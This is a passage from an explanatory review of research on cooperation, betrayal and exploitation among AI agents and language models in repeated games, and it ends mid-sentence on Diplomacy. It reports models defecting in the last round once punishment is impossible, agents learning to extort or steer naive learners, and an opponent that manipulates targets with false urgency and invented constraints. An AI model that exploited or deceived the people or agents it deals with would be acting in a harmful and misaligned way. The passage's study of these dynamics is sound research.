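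Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson offered a rival explanation in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), in which players have no limits but are unsure about each other. Suppose a partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. A player who defects throughout scores 14 against the first type and 10 against the second. A player who cooperates in round 1, continues only if the partner cooperated too, and defects in round 10 scores 32 against the first and 9 against the second. The second plan is better when p exceeds 1/19, or about 5%, so a small chance of meeting a cooperator is enough to make a selfish player behave like one until the last round.

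### When the end is unknown

Players cannot use backward induction if they do not know which round is the last. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects from the first round on gets 5 points and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.99, cooperating earns 300 points on average and defecting earns 104, while at δ = 0.3 they earn about 4.3 and 5.4.

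The same formula applies to a game that never ends if δ is the player's discount factor, so an agent that cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues found the reverse in Gathering, because defecting there brought extra apples later and no punishment that the agents could anticipate.

An unknown end does not guarantee cooperation, though. By the folk theorem, a standard result about endlessly repeated games, any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could get if the others did their best to limit its payoff. The possible equilibria include steady cooperation, permanent defection and many unequal arrangements in between.

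### Language models in ten-round games

A language model in a repeated game usually doesn't need to count rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave models the total number of rounds and the full record of play in their prompts. Neyman's obstacle disappears in such a game, and the remaining question is whether a model works out the advantage of defecting in the last round and acts on it.

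The study, from April 2026, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three in which players contribute to a shared fund. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the options had neutral letters as labels so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the models' choices. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and simple fixed strategies such as grim trigger. Nine leading models played only the fixed strategies.

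The models differed much more in cooperation than in strategic skill. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordinating with a partner and from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth, which covers tasks such as guessing how many steps ahead others will think. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a human average of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

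Successive generations moved in opposite directions at two developers:

| OpenAI | Cooperation | Google | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% |

If general progress pushed models towards exploitation, cooperation should fall in both columns. The OpenAI column also mixes progress with size, since the Nano models are smaller than the Minis, and the much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso suggests that within a generation, larger models may cooperate more. Anthropic's models fit that pattern, with two small Haiku models at about 40% and four larger models at 69% to 71.5%. But some of the gap may come from the opponents, since the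 larger models faced only fixed strategies, while the Haiku models also faced other language models, some of which nearly always defected.

The evidence on leading models is also limited, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The paper's trial counts are inconsistent, since it reports 54,560 trials for the first experiment but only 51,906 in total.

### What happened in round 10

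Models that had behaved similarly in earlier rounds diverged in round 10, the last round, when no opponent could punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and stayed above 54% through round 9, but neither it nor Gemini 3.1 Pro ever cooperated in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 began at nearly 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% in every round.

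Opus's cooperation rate may have fallen from nearly 100% to 57% because it kept reciprocating its opponents' moves, not because it became more inclined to defect at the end. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If it kept to those rates in round 10, 57% cooperation would mean that about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9.

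Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the 1982 theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a good reputation and exploits it at the end. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this comparison, as it shifts from trust and reputation to defecting in round 10, and Gemini 3 Pro evidently both found and used the betrayal strategy.

The Claude result is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, noting that they still wrote about fairness in the last round. But he also acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to such decisions. A model that sees it could gain points by defecting but still cooperates has the capability without the propensity, while one that never works out the advantage hasn't found the strategy. Both would cooperate in round 10, so we can't distinguish them by their choices alone.

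### Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway

It helps to ask models what they expect their partners to do, as de Melo, Feng and colleagues did in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026). Models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma framed as an investment game. Each player got 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. The partners followed scripts. A generous script always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, while an extortionate one exploited cooperation and cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating. Before play, each model learned whether its partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and after each round it saw a picture of the partner's facial expression.

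The researchers compared three newer models, which reason at length before answering, with three older ones, which do not. The table gives the share of games in which each model cooperated in the last round with a generous partner, combining all facial expressions. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

| Player | Good reputation | Unknown | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
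| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (older) | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (older) | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (newer) | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of these games, although it often predicted that its partner would cooperate. For partners with a good reputation and friendly expressions, its average forecast was 0.88, where 1 means certain cooperation. Self-protection cannot explain defecting against partners it rated so likely to cooperate, so GPT-5.2 was defecting to earn 7 points instead of 5.

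GPT-5.2's overall cooperation rate would not have shown this. It cooperated in 54.4% of all rounds, compared with 42.9% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o almost always cooperated to the end with partners of good or unknown reputation. A model's average cooperation rate can rise while the model becomes more willing to betray a partner when betrayal is safe.

The study also makes it less likely that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to see the advantage of defecting. In a separate test, the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating paid more whatever the partner did. The older models cooperated about 60% of the time, while all three newer ones cooperated every time. This suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 can recognize an option that is always better, as defection is in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Recognizing it in one game does not prove that the model recognized it in the other, but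 it now seems more likely that the model was unwilling to defect than that it didn't see the advantage.

De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The end-game results also show no sign of a uniform effect, since one newer model always cooperated, one never did, and one varied its choices with reputation and expressions. The setting also matters. Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as defecting universally in round 10, but Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 55 of its 90 final rounds here, after being told it was investing alongside a person.

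### Longer memory, less cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that remembering the last round or two helps agents cooperate, but that longer memory often makes them cooperate less. Some memory should help because an agent that forgets the last round cannot punish a defection or return a favor.

They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each copy could see, from none to 80. The prompt told the models to maximize their long-run total and gave a 99% chance of another round, so foresight favored cooperation. The study, from May 2026, used seven open models, all smaller than the leading commercial ones, and four games:

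- a prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it in a fund that grows by half and is shared equally;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players name amounts and the lower bidder takes a bonus at the other's expense;
- a trust game, in which one player can take 20 points by defecting on a cooperator, when mutual cooperation pays 10 each.

Most models cooperated little in the public goods and trust games when they had no memory of past rounds. Letting them see one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as models could see more rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds and in 20.6% when it could see 80.

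The other ten combinations, which Liu and colleagues call immune, kept cooperation at about 95% or more:

| Model | Games in which it was immune |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prisoner's dilemma, public goods, Traveler's Dilemma |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Prisoner's dilemma, public goods, trust game |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | Prisoner's dilemma, Traveler's Dilemma |
| Gemma-3-12B | Prisoner's dilemma |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prisoner's dilemma |
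| GPT-OSS-20B | None |
| Mistral-7B | None |

Model size does not explain the pattern. GPT-OSS-120B has nearly four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it was immune in one game and Qwen was immune in three. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 92.7% to 7.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that immunity depends on how well a model's reasoning fits a particular game rather than on general ability.

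The two groups are not clearly separated. The 18 declines include Mistral-7B's in the trust game, from 37.8% to 34.8%, while Qwen counts as immune in the same game even though its cooperation dipped to about 90% at one memory length.

Longer memory made defection more common, but it did not make exploitation profitable. When Gemma-3-12B could see 80 rounds of the trust game instead of two, its average score fell from 8.59 to 5.19 points a round. The agents mostly kept retaliating against each other, because one early defection stayed on the record and prompted more. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially, confirming that the content of the record mattered more than its length.

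To find out what protected the immune combinations, the researchers counted words in the models' written reasoning. The reasoning in immune combinations contained more forward-looking words, such as "future" and "reputation", relative to words about risk and past patterns. The team then trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate, which would make it easy to exploit.

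Reasoning before each move often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the trust game if it answered at once, but only 6.9% of the time if it reasoned first. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B never cooperated without reasoning and cooperated 53% of the time with it.

In Liu and colleagues' study, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma round once it had any memory. In Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent had defected. The prospect of future rounds may explain the difference, since most of Affonso's games had a known end, but the instructions and opponents also differed.

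Liu and colleagues also paired agents with unequal memories, which comes closest to testing whether the better-equipped agent exploits the other. In the trust game, copies of Llama-4-Scout that could see two rounds cooperated 32.3% of the time with copies that could see 80, while the copies that could see 80 cooperated only 4.2% of the time. When both copies could see only two rounds, they cooperated 45.2% of the time. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less in all five models tested this way.

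## Exploiting another agent's learning: extortion and opponent shaping

Extortion relies on a partner who keeps responding to score more, whereas betrayal in the last round profits a player because the partner has no chance to respond. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix how the two players share their gains, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant, after the matrix algebra in their proof.

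### How an extortioner fixes the shares

With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round. An extortioner enforces this relation between the two players' long-run average scores:

own score − 1 = χ (other's score − 1)

The number χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points over mutual defection for every point its partner gains. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, give a general formula for these strategies. One of the strategies it yields for χ = 3 works as follows:

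| Last round | (own points − 1) − 3 (other's points − 1) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 11/13 (or 22/26) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13 | 1/2 (or 13/26) |
| Only the partner cooperated | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The relation can be derived by counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, then subtracting the extortioner's last move from each chance in the last column to get the change in its cooperation. After mutual cooperation, the change is 22/26 − 1 = −4/26. In the other three rows, the changes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. Each change is 1/26 of the number in the middle column. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The middle column must therefore average zero too, which is the relation above. The partner's choices affect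 only how often each row occurs.

Against a partner who always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. The extortioner stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and starts again with probability 7/26, so on average both players cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds and the extortioner defects in the other 4. The extortioner averages 41/11, or 3.73 points per round, and the partner averages 21/11, or 1.91, compared with 3 each under mutual cooperation.

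The partner's best reply is still to cooperate every time. The partner can change only the size of the gains, not their ratio, and cooperating in every round makes them as large as possible. A partner that always defects gets 1, and so does one that plays tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forces the two scores to be equal and the relation allows equal scores only at 1. A partner that learns only from its own score will therefore tend to learn full cooperation.

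Two extortioners who meet get 1 point each. If both use χ = 3, each one's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's. Each gain must then be nine times itself, so both are zero. As a fixed strategy, extortion therefore doesn't satisfy the third premise of the argument for a yes answer, that exploitation still benefits the exploiter when the other agents are also capable.

Extortion is much easier to carry out than to discover. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out that an extortioner needs to remember only the previous round, yet researchers had studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma for decades before Press and Dyson noticed the strategy. Extortion is also closely related to fair play, since an extortioner with χ = 1 can be the same as tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

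### Partners who refuse

If an extortioner never changes its strategy, a partner that can change its own does best by cooperating fully. Chen and Fu reversed these roles and looked for fixed strategies the partner could use so that the extortioner earns less the more unequal a share it demands. They called these strategies "unbending".

For example, suppose the partner uses a generous zero-determinant strategy that keeps its shortfall from 3 points at twice the extortioner's. An extortioner with χ = 3 then averages 2.2 points and the partner averages 1.4. Lowering χ to 1.5 raises these averages to 2.5 and 2, and both approach 3 as χ approaches 1. An extortioner that adjusts χ to raise its own score will therefore end up offering equal shares.

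The partner can refuse with only one round of memory and no ability to learn. Until the extortioner changes course, though, refusing earns the partner 1.4 points instead of the 1.91 it could get by giving in. Being better at learning can be a disadvantage here, because the player that adapts is the one that gives way.

Experiments testing extortion against people have had mixed results. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs scored above the payoff for mutual cooperation. Chen and Fu cite other experiments in which people often refused to cooperate fully with extortioners because they cared about fairness. The extortioners lost more from this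 than the people did.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

Naive learners usually settle on mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a simple explanation. In its version of the game, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. Let r be the probability that the partner cooperates after the player cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the player defects. Each extra act of cooperation loses the player c and brings back r × b on average, so cooperating a little more often raises its payoff only if r is greater than c/b.

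If c is half of b, the partner must be more than 50 percentage points likelier to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Two partners with random starting policies will rarely be that responsive, so each learns to cooperate less. As each becomes less likely to return cooperation, r falls further, and both end up always defecting.

A naive learner treats r as fixed. Its own behavior could raise r by teaching the partner that cooperation brings cooperation, but its learning rule doesn't account for that effect. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a rule that does, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to score more against the policy its partner will have after the partner's next update. Two LOLA agents can discover tit-for-tat. However, a LOLA agent has to know how its partner learns, looks only a step or so ahead, and assumes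 that the partner is naive, even if the partner is another LOLA agent.

### Learning to steer a learner

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed these limits by making the partner's learning part of a larger game. Their method, M-FOS, has no built-in description of how the partner learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, training works like this:

1. Both agents start with random policies, which give their chances of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the last round.
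2. They play a repeated game and receive their long-run scores.
3. The partner updates its policy by its own rule. A naive learner takes one step towards a higher score.
4. The M-FOS agent's neural network takes in both policies and outputs a complete new policy for the next game.
5. After 100 such updates, the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the agent's total score over all the games, and the process starts again with new random policies.

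Because the total covers the whole series, the network can learn to give up points in early games if that makes the partner easier to exploit later. Each player received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 they would have received by always defecting.

| Partner of the M-FOS agent | M-FOS agent's score | Partner's score |
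|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, the M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and defection. The learner scored −2.14, which is worse than it would have done by always defecting. Even an extortioner cannot do this to a partner that always plays its best reply. The M-FOS agent could because a naive learner moves towards its best reply in small steps, and the agent changed its own policy before the learner got there.

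Lu and colleagues then tried a partner without this weakness, which could see the M-FOS agent's next policy and work out the best reply. The M-FOS agent still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. As far as Lu and colleagues know, no learning algorithm had discovered that strategy before. Calculating better did not protect the partner from extortion, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate.

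The victory over LOLA depended on how the researchers trained the network. They tried two methods on the same kind of agent, with the same goal, and reported the better result for each pairing. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, found the exploitative strategy. A standard reinforcement learning method did not, and its agent scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is almost exactly mutual cooperation.

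Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, mostly by playing something like tit-for-tat, but only with a training schedule that paired each agent with naive learners at first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because independent learning by two agents in such games is unstable, and the outcome depends heavily on where the agents start.

### Larger games and the need for memory

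The policies in those games consist of a few numbers, so the M-FOS agent could read its partner's policy directly. In a larger game, an agent sees only what its partner does. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of memory that help. History covers the current game, and an agent needs it to reward or punish recent moves. Context covers earlier games against the same partner, which show how the partner is changing as it learns.

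Their method, Shaper, keeps both in one recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network clears its memory only when a new partner arrives, not between games. Khan and colleagues compared how Shaper, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd (an earlier method with no memory of its own) performed against naive learners. The table lists the shaping agent's score first.

| Shaping method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid |
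|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

Matching pennies gives the clearest evidence that memory helps an agent exploit a learner. The partner can learn to counter any fixed pattern of play, so the agent must track what the partner has learned and change its play again. The Good Shepherd could not do this and only broke even. In another test, the naive learner stopped learning after two games. Shaper detected the change and exploited the frozen policy, averaging −0.8, while a version without context averaged only −1.25.

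Opponent shaping is not always exploitative, and in the grid game it benefited both agents. Agents walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when two of them interact, each one's mix of coins sets its chance of cooperating. Early on, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect ones. That left its partner with cooperate coins, and the partner learned that cooperating brought reward. Shaper and its partner then each scored about four times as much as two naive learners did. With M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, the naive partner outscored the agent shaping it.

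### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners get stuck at mutual defection because neither changes its strategy, but they can escape if both keep learning. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents against naive learners, and the agents learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners then played and learned from each other, both became cooperative, because each one's extortionate policy rewarded the other for cooperating more.

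The learning-aware agents reached this result only when naive learners were present. In mixed groups, they learned to exploit the naive learners but cooperate with one another, without being told which were which. In groups with no naive learners, they stayed in mutual defection. To discover that its behavior changes what a partner learns, an agent must see the partner learning. It can see this in naive learners, which update after every game, but learning-aware agents update only after a long series of games.

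In one case, more foresight made two equally matched LOLA agents do worse. They learned to cooperate when each anticipated a few of the other's updates, but both scored poorly when they anticipated many. Meulemans and colleagues checked whether the agents with more foresight were simply defecting by training a new naive learner against one of them. The agent extorted the naive learner, so the two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other.

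The researchers also used CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Either player can clean the river, which earns nothing directly, or fire a beam that freezes the other for a while. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to fire less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by older methods, though they may have earned less than if both players had shared the cleaning equally.

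Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026) that agents don't need separate naive partners if they can adapt within a single game. They trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half the time the partner was another learning agent, and half the time it followed a randomly chosen fixed strategy. Nobody told the agents which kind they faced, so they learned to work it out from the partner's moves and adjust.

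This ability made them vulnerable to extortion, which a new agent learned when the researchers trained it against a frozen copy of one of them. When two such extortioners faced each other, they moved towards cooperation, as in the 2024 study. They moved to mutual defection instead if the researchers either removed the fixed strategies from training, which left agents little reason to learn to adapt, or told the agents at the start who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to learn about it from its moves, so the partner can't influence the agent by changing them. In these experiments, agents cooperated only if they were flexible enough for others to exploit.

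Agents can also learn to shape others through methods that build in cooperation. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained agents to favor actions that benefit the partner when past dealings have gone well, and to avoid such actions when they have gone badly. The agents learned something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple coin-collecting game, they cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, although they could have exploited it, and partners that always defected did not exploit them. How an agent uses its influence over a learner therefore depends partly on its training objective, which is a matter of propensity rather than capability.

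### Language models that shape and exploit

In October 2025, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could steer another's training through play alone. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, so they had the same network size and the same initial knowledge. They differed in two ways:

- The naive learner saw only the last round and updated after every game of 20 rounds.
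- The shaper also saw a running count of all the outcomes so far, and updated only after five games, to raise its total over all five.

After training, each pair played 100 more games. The figures are average points per round, and the payoffs differ from game to game.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
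| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper needed both the longer time horizon and the extra information. When the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a summary of the current game, that learner did not learn to shape its partner. In repeats of the main experiment, the shaper exploited partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time.

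The prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than extortion. The partner averaged 0.10 but would have got at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not found its best reply. It kept cooperating while the shaper slowly stopped. The gap of almost four points therefore measures how badly this learner could be misled, not how a partner would fare if it reasoned about the game before each move. The players also could not talk. The study used only one small model, so it leaves open whether larger models would be better shapers or harder targets.

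An opponent can learn to exploit a language model even if the model isn't learning. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), an opponent optimized for profit in four economic games learned to use false urgency, invented procedures and plausible-sounding constraints. Its targets sometimes accepted deals that lost them money, even though they could easily have avoided a loss. Most of the messages looked like ordinary negotiation, so a security check might not flag them.

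### Is the gap more important than the level?

These results suggest that exploitation depends more on the capability gap between agents than on their overall capability. An agent that can steer others' learning extorts a partner that cannot, but may cooperate with one that can. If so, improving all agents together could reduce exploitation, while improving only a few would increase it.

The best recent support comes from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers trained a network, DUOS, to serve as an agent's learning rule. After each match, it uses the agent's own experience to adjust the agent's policy, without access to the partner's policy or learning rule. When a DUOS agent played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end and the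 DUOS agent in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the DUOS agent's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. The agent evidently gained its advantage by changing its policy as the partner learned.

The DUOS rule exploited a weaker learner, but two agents using it cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds. However, the training favored cooperation. When copies played each other in training, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of their two scores, which removed any benefit from exploiting a copy. The result therefore doesn't show that two purely selfish agents would have learned to cooperate without this help.

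Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, provides clear counterexamples. In Lu and colleagues' version, a crash cost each player 100 points. LOLA agents learned to drive straight ahead, which worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, crashing about 86% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' version, M-FOS and Shaper agents had trained only against naive learners, and did worse against copies of themselves than any other method did. Naive learners did much better against their own copies. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents, which had also trained against each other, averaged −0.01, close to the 0 points for both swerving. Whether equals cooperate can therefore depend on whether they trained against equals.

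A more farsighted agent can also lose to a less farsighted one. In Lu and colleagues' Chicken game, M-FOS scored −0.94 against LOLA's 0.87, even though it could plan over 100 updates. M-FOS had to start with a random policy, and LOLA was already driving straight after its first update. When the researchers let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it won 0.5 to −1.5. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, naive learners outscored DUOS, M-FOS and Shaper at Chicken. Committing early in this game can help an agent more than modelling the other player better, much as a player who refuses to give in can wear down an extortioner.

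Large gaps can also benefit both sides. In Stag Hunt, the language-model shaper raised its partner's score from 1.30 to 3.96, because the shaper did best when both hunted the stag. The naive partners in Khan and colleagues' grid game also gained. In games like matching pennies, where one player's best outcome requires the other to do badly, shaping produced only exploitation.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that differences between agents can produce cooperation even among naive learners, which don't try to shape each other. They simulated populations of 2,500 agents, each adjusting its policy to do better against all the others. When all the agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When speeds varied widely, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections. The slow learners would still return cooperation after the fast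 ones had stopped, and this eventually made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate again. Unequal speeds are not essential, since adding a little random noise to equally fast learners had a similar effect.

A lasting advantage need not come from greater general capability either. *When Agents Lie* (2026) put leading language models from different developers into groups of five to play ten rounds. Some models consistently earned more than others because they interpreted public announcements differently. The differences appeared immediately and did not shrink with repeated play.

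These experiments support a narrower claim than the one about gaps. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can anticipate and influence its partner's learning can exploit a partner that cannot, but this advantage often disappears when both are equally able to do so. In other games, the payoffs, the agents' training partners and the order in which they commit themselves can matter more than the gap. The studies varied how agents learn and how far ahead they look, but not their general ability. Defense can improve too. After Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against opponents built to exploit it, the most that such an opponent could gain from it in matching pennies fell from 0.376 to 0.144 points a round.

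## Making and breaking alliances in games with many players

In a two-player game, a player whose partner exploits it can only accept this or stop cooperating. A third player gives both the exploited player and its partner another possible ally. This outsider can offer either of them a reward for breaking the alliance, and the other can make a counteroffer.

### Three players and 100 points

In the majority game, three players have 100 points to divide, and any two of them can impose a split on the third. Suppose A and B agree to take 50 each. C, who would get nothing, offers A 60 and keeps 40. B, who would now get nothing, offers C an even split, and C accepts because 50 is more than 40.

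| Agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A and C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B and C | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A now has nothing and can start the bidding again. Whatever the split, two players can do better by making a new deal. Each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' combined shares add up to 200 points. At least one pair must therefore hold no more than 66.7 points, and those two players can take all 100 and divide the extra 33.3 or more between them.

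A needed only one step of reasoning to see that 60 is better than 50. To know whether betraying B would leave it better off, A also had to predict what B and C would do next. If B's counteroffer succeeds with probability p and leaves A with nothing, A can expect 60(1 − p) points from switching, which is more than 50 only if p is below 1/6. An agent that looks one step ahead will betray B, while one that looks two steps ahead may stay loyal. But if A can wait to switch until B has no time left to respond, looking further ahead helps A betray B successfully.

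### Learning to form an alliance

An agent has to form an alliance before it can break one, and simple learners often fail to form them. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. It defines an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that two players face once the behavior of the others is fixed. The researchers generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player, and tried eleven fixed policies for one of the players. In 54% of the games, at least one of these policies left the other two players in a social dilemma.

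They then trained agents on a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own color. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to someone else or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins 1 point, and players who tie for first place share it. Suppose the third player throws everything away, and the other two each either give all their chips to the other or throw them away:

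| | Other gives | Other throws away |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **Throw away** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents did what naive learners usually do in one: they soon threw away every chip and settled for a three-way tie. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's gifts, that other agent learned to give, and the two of them shut out the third. The agents could learn to maintain an alliance with an already reliable partner but couldn't start one.

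Hughes and colleagues next let the agents sign contracts, each naming a partner and an action for both sides. If two agents proposed the same contract, the game forced them to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently beat a third that couldn't. When all three could, they competed to be in the winning pair, much like the players in the majority game.

In a final version, agents were free to break a contract but lost 1 point if they had not fulfilled it within six steps. This penalty was as large as the whole prize, so agents could not gain by breaking a contract. They still needed help to learn to sign. At first they acted at random and broke contracts by accident, so they would have learned from the penalties never to sign anything. The researchers pushed them to sign random contracts during training until they were competent enough to keep them. The agents eventually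 formed alliances, though they gave fewer chips than when contracts were binding.

Cooperation is the harder strategy to learn in Gifting, as in Wolfpack. The researchers did not vary network size, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger networks would have found alliances without contracts.

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling a majority of the provinces marked as supply centers. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies make faster progress than players who act alone. The players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

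Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze the agents' networks and added one of two methods of negotiation:

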